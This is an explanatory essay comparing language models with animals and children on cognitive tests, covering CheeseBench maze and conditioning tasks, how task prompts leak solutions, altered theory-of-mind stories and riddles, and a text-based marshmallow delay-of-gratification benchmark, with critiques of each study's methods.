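| Morris water maze | Find an escape platform using landmarks | 20 | 500 | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one hole that leads out | 16 | 300 | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal through branching corridors | 40 | 300 | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm of a T | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms | 20 | 400 | 70% |
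| Delayed non-match to sample | See a symbol, wait, then choose a different one | 100 | 50 | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers | 50 | 100 | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments at a signal, before a shock | 40 | 50 | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Favor the chamber that came with a reward | 12 | 300 | 75% |

The last column gives Bugaud's estimates of how often trained rodents succeed, which average 78.9%. The trial counts are for the open-weight models in the first version.

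The prompt is the same for every task and doesn't mention platforms, levers or food. It places the model in "a behavioral experiment" and tells it to maximize its total reward, which stands in for a rat's hunger. The PyPI page for installing *CheeseBench* shows that the prompt also explains the arrows and states that walls block movement. Bugaud added general advice, such as repeating actions that bring a positive reward, changing those that bring a negative one, and keeping track of position. The model starts with a strategy for learning from rewards but has to discover what earns them.

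### One trial in the radial maze

The radial arm maze has a central platform with eight arms, four of which have food at the end. *Robust training attenuates TBI-induced deficits in reference and working memory* describes training rats on it. The researchers first restricted the rats' food until the animals fell to 85% of their normal weight, and let them explore the maze for three to six days. Each rat then had ten trials a day for six days, with food always in the same four arms.

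Suppose the arms are numbered 1 to 8 and the food is in arms 1, 3, 4 and 6. A rat eats the food in arm 1, finds nothing in arm 2 and eats the food in arm 3. It now needs to remember that arms 4 and 6 contain food and that arm 2 doesn't, which will still be true on later trials. It also needs to remember that it has emptied arms 1 and 3, which will be true only until the experimenter refills them for the next trial. *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories* calls the first kind of memory reference memory and the second working memory. Under the definitions in *Treadmill Exercise Prevents Cognitive Impairments in Adolescent Intermittent Ethanol Rats*, going back to arm 1 on the same trial would be a working-memory error, and entering arm 2 again on a later trial would be a reference-memory error.

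A model playing the text version can see where it is but has to keep track of where it has been. With five exchanges in view and eight commands in each, it can see at most its last 40 commands, while a trial can last 400 steps. Once an early visit drops out of view, only the model's note can preserve it. The note could be as short as "food in 1, 3, 4, 6; already eaten 1 and 3", which easily fits into 500 characters. But the model has to update the "already eaten" part after each visit and clear it when a new trial begins.

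An agent can also collect all the food with very little memory by going around the maze clockwise and entering every arm in turn. It needs to know only which arm it has just left. It wastes time in the four empty arms but never enters the same arm twice. An experimenter could rule out this method by first opening four arms chosen at random, then opening all eight with food only in the ones that had been closed. An agent without a record of its earlier visits would then go back to empty arms.

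The standard for success is also unclear. Bugaud describes the task as visiting all four baited arms without revisiting any, but says the text version omits a penalty for revisits. If a trial counts as a success whenever the agent finds all the food in time, a model can enter the same arm repeatedly and still pass. The rodent reference of 70% is for collecting all the food with no working-memory errors, which is a harder standard.

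### The results

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7% in the revised version, above the rodent reference of 78.9%. The best open-weight model scored 68.0%, and an agent choosing commands at random scored 38.0%.

The first version had shown a much larger gap between models and rodents. The best of its six models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 52.6%, and versions with four and ten times as many parameters did no better. Two of the six did worse than the random agent, which scored 32.1%. A random agent has an advantage because it keeps moving around the maze and never writes an invalid command, whereas the models sometimes wasted steps on replies the software could not read.

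Results on the radial maze changed most between the two versions. In the first, the best result was 5%, or one successful trial in 20. Bugaud attributed this to the difficulty of keeping track of events within a trial, and thought that larger models alone would not close the gap with rodents. In the revision, no open-weight model passed more than 10% of the trials, but frontier models reached 100%, so not all language models share the difficulty. Frontier developers change training methods as well as model size, so the result doesn't show whether size alone was enough. It also doesn't show whether the successful models remembered which arms they had visited or simply went around the maze in order.

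The first version included a simple learning program that helps show what the other tasks measure. It chooses actions by their stored values, like the model-free agent described earlier, but can also plan a route back to a goal it has already found. It failed every trial on the spatial tasks, so it averaged 31.2%, about the same as the random agent. But it scored 98% in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box, which Bugaud credits to the stored values rather than to planning.

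Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 94% in the operant chamber, and Bugaud reasonably takes this as evidence that language models can learn simple associations from what they read during a task. But the score is not evidence of goal-directed action, because CheeseBench never devalues the reward, so an agent acting from habit would score the same.

### Why did better models do worse in the shuttle box?

The shuttle box has two compartments. When a signal comes on, the agent has to move to the other compartment before a shock. In the text version, the shock is a negative reward. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 95% of trials, but most of the frontier models succeeded on only 10% to 40%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the frontier models had only ten trials.

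The decline began among the open-weight models, where the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded on only 35% of trials, well below its smaller relative. One possible explanation is that the shuttle box rewards constant movement. An agent that keeps moving between compartments will sometimes cross while the signal is on, even if it hasn't noticed it. A more careful agent might stay where it is to see what happens, and receive the shock. Sending commands in batches makes waiting riskier, because a model that sends eight "stay" commands at once can't react if the signal appears after the second.

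Experiments with rats suggest that activity matters there too. In *Long-term moderate treadmill exercise promotes stress-coping strategies in male and female rats*, Lalanza, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues (2015) gave rats 30 shuttle-box trials a day for five days. Each trial began with ten seconds of light and tone, followed by a shock of up to 20 seconds that stopped when the rat crossed to the other compartment. Female rats moved between the compartments more than males before training, and they learned to avoid the shock sooner. The researchers note that active rats usually learn this task faster, while anxious rats tend to freeze. A rat may therefore fail to cross even if it knows what the signal means.

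Lalanza and colleagues also counted how often the rats crossed during the 40-second pauses between trials, when there was nothing to avoid. The same count would help interpret the models' scores. If Qwen2.5-VL-32B crossed as often without the signal as with it, its 95% score would mostly reflect constant movement. If it crossed mainly during the signal, it had learned what the signal meant, and the frontier models' failures would need another explanation.

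### How the interface changes one model's score

Bugaud ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 15 trials on each of the nine tasks under each of several settings. The model performed better when given less of its own history.

| Past exchanges in view | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 57.0% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 26.7% |

The number of commands allowed in each reply also mattered.

| Commands per reply | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
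|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 28.9% | 51.9% | 45.9% | 20.0% |

The score ranged from 20% to 57% with no change to the model. These results support Bugaud's conclusion that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

The individual comparisons are less reliable. Four of the experiments include the default setting of five past exchanges and eight commands, with scores of 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. These runs should have differed only by chance, but the highest and lowest scores are almost 16 points apart. If all 135 trials in a run were independent, most runs would fall within about eight points of the true rate. The trials may not be independent, because a model that works out a task early and writes a good note could succeed on many later trials.

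Differences smaller than this spread are weak evidence that a setting matters. For example, Bugaud reports that asking the model to reason step by step made it score 31.9%, compared with 46.7% for the standard prompt. But the standard prompt produced 31.1% in another run. The advantage of four commands over eight is also too small to mean much. The effect of history is more convincing because the gap is 30 points and the score fell at every step. The drop with 16 commands per reply, which requires the model to plan far ahead without seeing any results, is also more convincing.

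Bugaud suggests that the model has trouble picking out the useful parts of a long history, and that with only one exchange in view it relies on its notes. Another possible explanation is the copying that Gumaan found in small models, because a longer history contains more old commands to repeat. An experimenter could test this by keeping ten past exchanges in view but removing the commands, leaving only the grids and rewards. If the score recovered, copying would be the more likely cause. Both explanations may apply only to small models, since Bugaud tested history length on a single model with seven billion parameters.

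### Does Claude outperform a rat?

The comparison between Claude's 86.7% and the rodents' 78.9% is much weaker than it looks, partly because of how Bugaud calculated the models' scores. The revised benchmark shows each apparatus in three ways: a map from above, a cropped view centered on the agent, and a rough three-dimensional view drawn in text characters. For each task, the overall score counts only the view in which the model did best.

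This favors the models because, with few trials, the best of three results is partly luck. The frontier models had ten trials per task in each view. If a model's true success rate were 70% on every task in every view, its best result out of three would average about 82%, which is higher than the rodent reference. The advantage disappears on tasks that a model always passes or always fails, so Claude may have gained less.

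The random agent's score shows the same problem. The agent ignores the screen, so no view can help it, yet its score rose from 32.1% in the first version, which used only the map, to 38.0% in the revision. If Bugaud also scored the random agent by its best view, luck would explain at least part of the rise. A fairer method would choose the best view from one set of trials, then score the model on new trials in that view.

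The small number of trials is a separate problem. With ten trials on each of nine tasks, Claude's 86.7% corresponds to 78 successes out of 90, and the rodent reference to 71. Chance alone could easily move a score based on 90 trials by seven percentage points in either direction, which is nearly the whole difference between Claude and the rodents.

The rodent scores are also estimates, because no rat or mouse took the test in a form that Bugaud could score directly. Bugaud used published learning curves to estimate how often trained animals would succeed, which meant converting each experiment's usual measure into success or failure. This involves a lot of judgment. The Morris water maze experiment measured how far mice swam before they found the platform, and Bugaud had to estimate whether they would find it within the step limit. A limit of 500 steps on a grid has no obvious equivalent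 as a distance in water, and a more generous limit would have produced a higher figure than 85%. The models' version is also easier because the map shows the "hidden" platform as a symbol.

Bugaud describes the reference values as what animals achieve by the end of training, but the shuttle-box figure seems to be an average over all of training. It comes from the male rats that had exercised on a treadmill for 32 weeks in the experiment by Lalanza and colleagues. They avoided the shock on an average of 105.6 out of 150 trials, or 70%, including the early trials when they were still learning. By the third day they avoided it on about 82% of trials, and they stayed near that level. The female rats avoided it on 27 to 29 out of 30 trials by the fourth day, or at least 90%. Replacing 70% with 95% would raise the overall rodent reference to 81.7% and reduce Claude's lead to five points.

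The sources for the other values are uncertain too. The PyPI page lists the same nine percentages as Bugaud's article but cites different papers for five of them. It also gives session 10 for the shuttle box, where the article gives session 5. Independent experiments are unlikely to produce the same result in all five cases. The percentages look more like round estimates of typical performance, and Bugaud warns readers to treat them as rough reference points.

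Testing the animals directly would be better. *Humans Mice Navigate Mazes Alike* (Guimaraes, 2025) recorded how mice and people explored mazes and how much reward they collected. It also tested o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, in a text version that described only what was immediately in front of the agent, behind it and to either side. The model collected no reward. CheeseBench's map shows the whole apparatus at once, so a newer model's success on it doesn't show that the model could find its way through a maze it had to discover step by step.

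## How a task description can give away the solution

Leakage occurs when a task's wording or rendering gives the subject information that the original task required it to find out. A map of the whole maze is one example. A dog at a mesh fence has to notice that the fence blocks its way before it can look for a way around, but a model that reads "there is a fence between you and the food" has already been told this, so its success shows less than the dog's.

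### Five routes

A task description may name something that the animal or infant had to perceive. For example, "A transparent wall stands in front of the food" discloses a barrier that a cat might discover only by walking into it.

Naming an object's function can also give away the solution to a means-end task. Infants need months to learn that pulling a cloth brings a toy within reach, but a language model can get the fact that gray blocks move when pushed from one sentence in its prompt. Sometimes one word is enough, since "key" suggests a lock.

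Many prompts also state the goal, which a rat has to learn from its rewards. A model told to "reach the red ball" can skip that step.

Advice on strategy can give away even more. Telling an agent "if the way is blocked, look for a way around" gives it the solution to almost every detour task.

The fifth route is through a scenario that appeared in the model's training text. Psychologists have published the classic experiments together with the correct responses and discussions of what those responses mean. A model that recognizes the experiment could give the correct response however carefully the experimenter words the prompt.

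Whether a sentence in the task description gives away the solution depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Malek and colleagues gave their models every object's position and every rule of the grid world because they wanted to test planning separately from perception and rule learning. They describe the resulting scores as an upper bound on how well the same models would plan if they also had to see, remember and explore. Their results are good evidence of how well the models plan a detour in a known room, but not of whether they can discover that a detour is necessary.

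### One detour in three versions

The room below has seven columns and seven rows. The agent, A, has to reach the food, F. A transparent wall, W, runs across the room and leaves a gap only at the far left.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  F  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  W  W  W  W  W  W
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  A  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The food is four steps from the agent in a straight line. The shortest route takes ten steps (three left, four up, three right) and passes through the gap, which is one step farther from the food than the starting point is.

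An experimenter could describe this room in prose: "Food lies behind a transparent wall that is open at its left end. How do you reach it?" A second version could list the coordinates of the agent, the food and each piece of wall, and ask for a complete plan. In a third version, the model could see only an image from the agent's position and choose one step at a time. The prompt would list only the available commands, and after a blocked move the software would report that the agent had not moved.

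| What the model has to do | Prose | Coordinates | Images with collision feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the barrier | No | No | Yes, from faint edges or a failed move |
| Find the open end | No | Yes, by comparing coordinates | Yes, by exploring |
| Work out a route | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Keep track of its own position | No | Yes, while planning | Yes, from changing views |
| Remember where the food is | No | No | Yes, whenever it turns away |
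| Change course after a failed move | No | No | Yes, if it hits the wall |
| Resist heading straight for visible food | No | No | Possibly |

A correct answer to the prose version shows little more than that the model understands the question. The coordinate version requires planning, but the model never has to discover the wall. The image version is closest to what a dog faces. The last row is marked "possibly" because nobody knows whether an image of food attracts a model the way food attracts a dog. Even the image version would give away the solution if its prompt mentioned that some walls are transparent.

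### The hidden platform on the map

In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water with a platform just below the surface. The mouse can't see the platform, so at first it has to swim around to find it. On later trials it gets there faster by using landmarks around the pool. The task is difficult only because the platform is hidden, but CheeseBench draws the platform on the map as a symbol.

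Bugaud tested how much this gives away with a program that reads the map and searches for a path to any goal marker. It checks every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the marker. The program succeeded on 100% of water-maze trials without using a landmark or learning anything from one trial to the next. Bugaud acknowledges that the program achieved this score by reading a symbol rather than by spatial search. But the article's summary of what each task preserves still lists the water maze's "hidden goal" and says that the task requires spatial learning. The star maze also replaces the original's hidden goal with a visible marker, which the summary does note.

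The program's perfect score doesn't prove that the language models took the same shortcut. Bugaud told the program which symbol to look for, whereas a model has to learn this from its rewards or guess. But the guess is easy, because the maps mark goals with a G.

The first trial would show whether a model had guessed what the symbol means. A mouse searches slowly at first because the platform could be anywhere, but a model that understands the symbol should go almost straight there. The experimenter could also move the platform and its symbol after several trials. A mouse that relies on memory will search the old place first, while a model that follows the symbol will go directly to the new one. Bugaud reports success rates pooled over all trials, which can't distinguish remembering the location from following the symbol.

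Researchers who run the water maze with animals often include a control with a visible platform to check that the animals can see and swim well enough for the main test. CheeseBench's water maze is closer to that control than to the main test.

### What the Animal-AI prompt explained

Mecattaf and colleagues had three language models play the Animal-AI tasks. They argue that a prompt is less likely to hint at what is being tested when the task is set in a three-dimensional arena than when it is a written question. Images showed where objects were, so the text didn't have to, but the prompt still explained much of what other players had to work out.

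| Level | What the task tests | What the prompt told the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Preferences | Choosing the more rewarding food | Bigger balls are worth more, so get them first; leave green balls until last |
| 3. Static obstacles | Getting past walls and ramps | Some walls are transparent and block the way; purple ramps can be climbed |
| 4. Avoidance | Keeping away from harmful objects | Red puddles and red balls are fatal |
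| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Pushing a block to knock food off a ledge | Gray blocks are heavy but move if the agent runs into them |
| 7. Internal modelling | Acting from memory in the dark | The lights may go out, so use what you have learned about the arena |
| 8. Object permanence | Finding food that is out of sight | Food may not be visible at first, so explore and look all the way around |

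The prompt named things the models had to perceive, explained what objects do, stated the goal and recommended strategies. It is unknown whether the models also recognized the tasks from their training text.

These hints can't explain why the models did worse than the children, since any effect should have been helpful. They also rule out one explanation of the failures at level 3, that the models couldn't have known a transparent wall would stop them. The hints would matter more if a newer model did well. A model that passed level 2 with this prompt might only be comparing the sizes of balls as instructed, without having learned what they are worth.

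Removing every hint from the task description would give the agents less information than the children, whose video introduced the objects and controls. A fair comparison would give both groups the same explanation and leave them the same things to discover.

### Recognizing a famous test

The clearest evidence on recognition comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want. These tests are famous and appear many times in training text. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed them about as well as a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see inside, and reads its label, which says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

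In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe this.

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

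In another classic story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The usual question is where John thinks the cat is. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks it is, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seemed to be completing a familiar story without keeping track of who knew what.

Factors other than recall also influenced the answers. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag version, the model favored "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier draft of his article had reported the opposite result, which he traced to an accidental double space in the prompt.

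Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked more closely at why the transparent container causes errors. They gave GPT-4 14 stories of this type, 20 times each, with two possible answers. It was right only 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They then added one piece of information at a time:

| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
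|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| The character looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize its contents. They also argue that it wasn't relying only on superficial similarity to its training text, because the sentence that improved its answers didn't make the story any more like the familiar one. That is a reasonable argument against pure recall, but the 90% score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the sentence gives away the main inference that the altered story was meant to test. Pi and colleagues also cite evidence that people do relatively badly on the transparent version, so failing an altered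 test doesn't necessarily indicate memorization.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, have stronger evidence of recall because they measured memorization directly. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones, while 100 people averaged 51% and 81%.

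The researchers also showed each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. If memorized riddles were simply easier, models should have done better on both versions.

Researchers can also test whether the familiar wording causes the errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered known puzzles to make them easy, then moved the easy problems to new settings with different wording. Every model did better in the new settings, so the first scores understated how many of these problems the models could solve. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar errors in eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles, where models confidently repeated solutions that no longer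 applied.

Models that reason at length before answering seem less vulnerable. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that such models coped better with changes like Ullman's. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without extended reasoning, so their figures may overstate the problem for models that use it. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the 2025 experiment with easy puzzles, even the reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

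A published puzzle does not always prompt a model to recall its original solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original. Three fairly small models showed no detectable preference for the original, though the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Nobody knows whether those models had seen the puzzles in training.

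The same method would work for animal tests. A description of the classic detour test could put a dog on one side of a fence and food on the other, with an open gate directly between them. A model that still sent the dog around the end of the fence would probably be repeating the well-known solution.

### What a bare grid hides

Translating a task into text can also make it harder. A dog sees at a glance how long a fence is, but in the coordinate version of the room above, the wall is six separate entries in a list, and the model has to work out that they form a line with one gap. Malek and colleagues acknowledge that in their largest rooms, checking a plan against the long list of objects is a difficulty separate from planning.

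A map drawn in characters has a related problem. In a grid 32 characters wide, the cell directly below another comes 33 characters later in the text, counting the line break. An animal can see that the two squares touch, but the model has to infer it.

A task description can also leave information out. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that a model that has learned about the world only through language has never seen a transparent bag. The word "transparent" can therefore reveal what kind of wall is in the task without conveying what anyone looking at it would see.

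Using images doesn't fully solve this problem. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes giving models puzzles made of colored grids. The models did badly with images, but they sometimes stated the correct rule and then failed for an unrelated reason, such as misjudging the size of the grid. Replacing the colors with numbers removed a visual difficulty, and the models did better. But one of them based its rule on numerical properties of the codes, a shortcut unavailable to someone looking at colors.

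### Remedies and their costs

Neutral labels prevent a name from revealing what an object does. The prompt for the detour could call each piece of wall "object 7", and the model would have to bump into one to learn that it blocks the way. But the label also hides what an animal would see immediately. Experimenters could partly make up for this by letting the model try out the objects before the test, as animals in the cylinder task first take food from an opaque tube. They should also change the labels at random between runs so that the numbers follow no pattern.

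Novel variants make recall less useful, but only until models train on them. Ullman worried that this would happen to any published set of altered stories, and De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason. Malek and colleagues generated their rooms at random, which produces endless new layouts but no new kinds of problem. A variant may also be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to recall, so researchers need to test it on people and include a version with unfamiliar wording.

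Researchers can check a task with little effort by running a search program on it before testing any model. If the program solves a supposed memory task without memory, the task needs changing. But this check can find only the shortcuts that the programmer thought of, and the program's success doesn't show that a model used the same method.

Instruction-free prompts leave out the goal and the advice, but they still have to tell the model which commands it can give. This makes failure harder to interpret, because the model may not have realized there was anything to achieve. Bugaud tried a stripped-down prompt on one small model, which scored 36%. Its scores with the standard prompt ranged from below 36% to well above it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice helped.

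Experimenters can learn more by adding hints one at a time, as Pi and colleagues did with their stories. In the image version of the detour, the first prompt would list only the commands. The next would mention that some walls are transparent, and a third would also advise going around obstacles. If success rose sharply when the prompt mentioned transparent walls, the model's main difficulty was detecting the wall. If it rose only with the advice, the model had detected the wall but had not planned a route around it. A model that failed with all three prompts would probably have trouble steering or reading the images.

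## Delay of gratification: the marshmallow test and choices over time

Most people prefer two treats to one, and a treat now to a treat later. Psychologists set these preferences against each other in two kinds of test. An intertemporal choice is a single choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Delay of gratification means continuing to wait for a larger reward while a smaller one stays available. A saver who locks her money in a five-year account makes an intertemporal choice once. If she keeps the money in an ordinary account, she has to delay gratification whenever she sees something she wants to buy.

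The review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* draws the same distinction for animals and calls the two kinds of test delay choice and delay maintenance. In a choice task, the animal usually can't change its decision, as *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots* points out. In a typical result, from *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose the larger, delayed portion of food on 64% of trials when the delay was one minute and on 55% when it was two. These figures show how the apes weighed food against time, but not whether they could have kept waiting with the smaller portion within reach.

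### The marshmallow test

The psychologist Walter Mischel devised the best-known test of delay of gratification. An experimenter shows a child a treat, promises a larger reward if the child waits for her to return, and leaves the room. The child can ring a bell to bring her back early, but then gets only the smaller treat. *Relations among Temperament, Self-regulatory Strategies and Gender in Predicting Delay of Gratification* describes a later version with candy, in which the experimenter planned to return after 30 minutes but didn't tell the children how long they would have to wait.

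When the treat stayed in view and the children had nothing to distract them, most gave up before the limit of 15 or 20 minutes, after about six minutes on average. Children who waited longer went on to score higher on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and were less likely to abuse drugs. Many psychologists therefore treated waiting time as a measure of self-control.

*Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) showed that how long a child waits also depends on whether the child trusts the adult. Before the test, 28 children aged three to five did an art project. The experimenter offered each child worn crayons and promised to fetch better supplies if the child waited. She later made a similar promise about stickers. She kept both promises to half the children, but with the other half she came back empty-handed each time, apologized, and told the child to use the old materials.

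She then put a marshmallow on the table, promised a second one, and left for up to 15 minutes. There was no bell, and the child could eat the marshmallow. Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full time.

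Kidd and colleagues assigned the children to the two groups at random, so a difference in self-control is unlikely to explain the result. The two groups also seemed equally content at the start of the wait, judging by how much the children smiled and fidgeted. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* later found a smaller effect in the same direction. Children waited about 12 minutes in the baseline condition, but seven to nine minutes after an adult had failed to keep commitments, even when the outcome was positive.

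Uncertainty about the length of the wait can also make giving up reasonable. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* argues that in some situations, the longer people have waited, the longer they expect to keep waiting. Someone on hold may at first expect an answer within two minutes, but after 20 minutes she may reasonably suspect that nobody will answer for another 20. A child who waits six minutes and then eats the marshmallow may have made a similar judgment.

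### Chimpanzees and a tube of candy

Animals can't be told that waiting will earn them a second marshmallow, so experimenters let them watch the reward grow. Evans, Perdue and colleagues (2012), in *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, used a machine that dropped one candy into a transparent tube every ten seconds, up to 60. The chimpanzee could detach the tube and eat the candies at any time, but this ended the trial, so it had to wait ten minutes to get all 60.

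Four chimpanzees did the task alone and next to another chimpanzee that had its own tube. Two of them, Lana and Sherman, waited longer when alone, and the other two showed no clear difference. If seeing a neighbor eat made Lana and Sherman give up early, they should have stopped sooner on trials when the neighbor stopped sooner. Evans and colleagues found no such relationship, though they had only 11 or 12 suitable trials for each animal. In another experiment, some chimpanzees waited longer while a neighbor ate free candy than they had alone, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

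### Gemini and the marshmallow

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, turned the marshmallow test into a text task for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At each step, the software shows the model how many minutes have passed. The model writes out its thoughts, then answers "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while waiting for all 20 minutes earns 2. Unlike the models in most time-preference studies, this one has to decide again at every step.

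The researchers varied four things. Agents ran in groups of six and saw either one another's choices or only their own. A tool let each agent ask itself questions before it answered, and the prompt made this either optional or compulsory. The prompt could also assign the agent an age (child, adult or senior) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking or neutral), or leave either one out. This gave 64 combinations and 19,200 runs.

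Overall, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at the first opportunity and 11.6% ate later. The paper also gives 14.8 minutes as the median time before eating, which can't be right. Only 24.1% of the agents ate, so there is no time by which half of all agents had eaten. If the median covers only the agents that ate, it should be the time of the first opportunity, because more than half of them ate then.

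The "median" of 14.8 is probably a mislabeled mean, since the paper also gives 14.8 as the mean waiting time and that value fits the data. The researchers counted up to 19 steps per agent, so the agents that never ate contribute 0.759 × 19 = 14.4 steps to the mean. The remaining 0.4 would come from the later eaters if they lasted about three minutes on average.

### Measuring the pull of each condition

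A total of 24.1% doesn't show when agents eat or which conditions make them eat sooner. Manakina and colleagues therefore used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The hazard at a given minute is the chance that an agent eats then, provided it hasn't eaten already. If 100 agents are still waiting at minute 5 and two of them eat, the hazard at that minute is 2%. The model assumes that

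log(hazard ÷ (1 − hazard)) = baseline for that minute + effect of each condition

The quantity inside the logarithm is the odds of eating. Each condition multiplies these odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio, so a ratio above 1 means agents eat sooner.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only its own choices | Sees its peers' choices | 0.78 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.42 |
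| Child | Adult | 66.3 |
| Senior | Adult | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets | Craves sweets | 0.28 |
| No stated attitude to sweets | Craves sweets | 0.19 |
| Neutral about sweets | Craves sweets | 0.03 |

To see what a ratio of 66.3 means, suppose that an "adult" agent has a 0.1% chance of eating at each of 20 decisions. Its odds are 1 to 999, so the odds for a "child" are 66.3 to 999, which is a chance of about 6.2%. Over 20 decisions, about 2% of adults would eat, compared with 72% of children.

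The effect of peers is much smaller. Agents that saw only their own choices waited to the end in 76.3% of runs, and agents that saw their peers did so in 75.4%. Manakina and colleagues conclude that the sight of peers raises temptation, but other explanations are possible. Once a peer has eaten, the words "I eat the marshmallow" may appear in the text the model reads, and Gumaan found that small models tend to copy actions from their transcripts. The hazard model also leaves out how many peers had eaten by each minute, so it can't show whether agents were more likely to eat after others did. An experimenter could test this by scripting the peers to all eat at minute 3 in some runs and all wait in others. Reporting the peers' choices as code numbers in some of these runs would show whether the model was copying the words.

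Requiring agents to question themselves was meant to help them wait, but it reduced the share that waited to the end from 77.6% to 74.1%. The researchers suggest that the questioning draws attention to the temptation. Children who look at or handle the treat tend to wait less well than those who look away, according to *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success*. But writing more about its situation could also give the model more opportunity to act out its assigned character. Making it answer an unrelated question, such as a sum, would help test both explanations. If the sum had the same effect, neither would be a good explanation.

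### Who wants the marshmallow?

The personas had by far the largest effects. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, almost every agent waited to the end, whether or not it could see its peers. Removing only one also increased waiting, but by less. Nearly all the eating therefore depended on the assigned personas.

The agents referred to these characters in their reasoning, as in the researchers' example "I am a 75 years old and I crave sweets". An agent that reads this about itself and then eats a marshmallow is acting in character. The marshmallow test is also one of the most famous experiments in psychology, and its popular lesson is that young children find it hard to wait. A model told to be a child in this test could draw on that lesson. The odds ratio of 66.3 may therefore measure how strongly the model associates childhood with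 giving in.

To test this, the software could offer the "child" one unit of an invented resource now or two units later, without mentioning food. If the model still took the smaller reward much more often as a child than as an adult, it would be applying a general idea that children are impatient. If the difference mostly disappeared, the familiar marshmallow story or the idea that children love sweets would be a better explanation.

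### How patient does an agent have to be?

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each unit of delay. With a discount factor of γ per minute, a reward of 2 after 20 minutes is worth 2 × γ^20 now. The agent should be indifferent between eating and waiting when

2 × γ^20 = 1, so γ = (1/2)^(1/20) ≈ 0.966

An agent that discounts by less than about 3.4% per minute should wait, and a less patient one should eat immediately. At a discount factor of 0.98 per minute, the two marshmallows are worth 1.34 at the start, but at 0.95 they are worth 0.72.

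This is a very low threshold. A reward discounted at the break-even factor loses half its value every 20 minutes, so after a day, or 72 halvings, it is worth practically nothing. Anyone who plans for the next day must be far more patient than this. Steady discounting is therefore a poor explanation for why a child fails the test, and a loss of trust or a momentary impulse is more plausible.

The calculation also implies that an agent should eat at once or not at all if it knows when the wait will end. After ten minutes only ten remain, so at the break-even factor the larger reward has risen in value from 1 to 1.41, while the marshmallow on the table is still worth 1. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it becomes more worthwhile every minute. This holds for any way of discounting in which a reward gains value as it comes closer.

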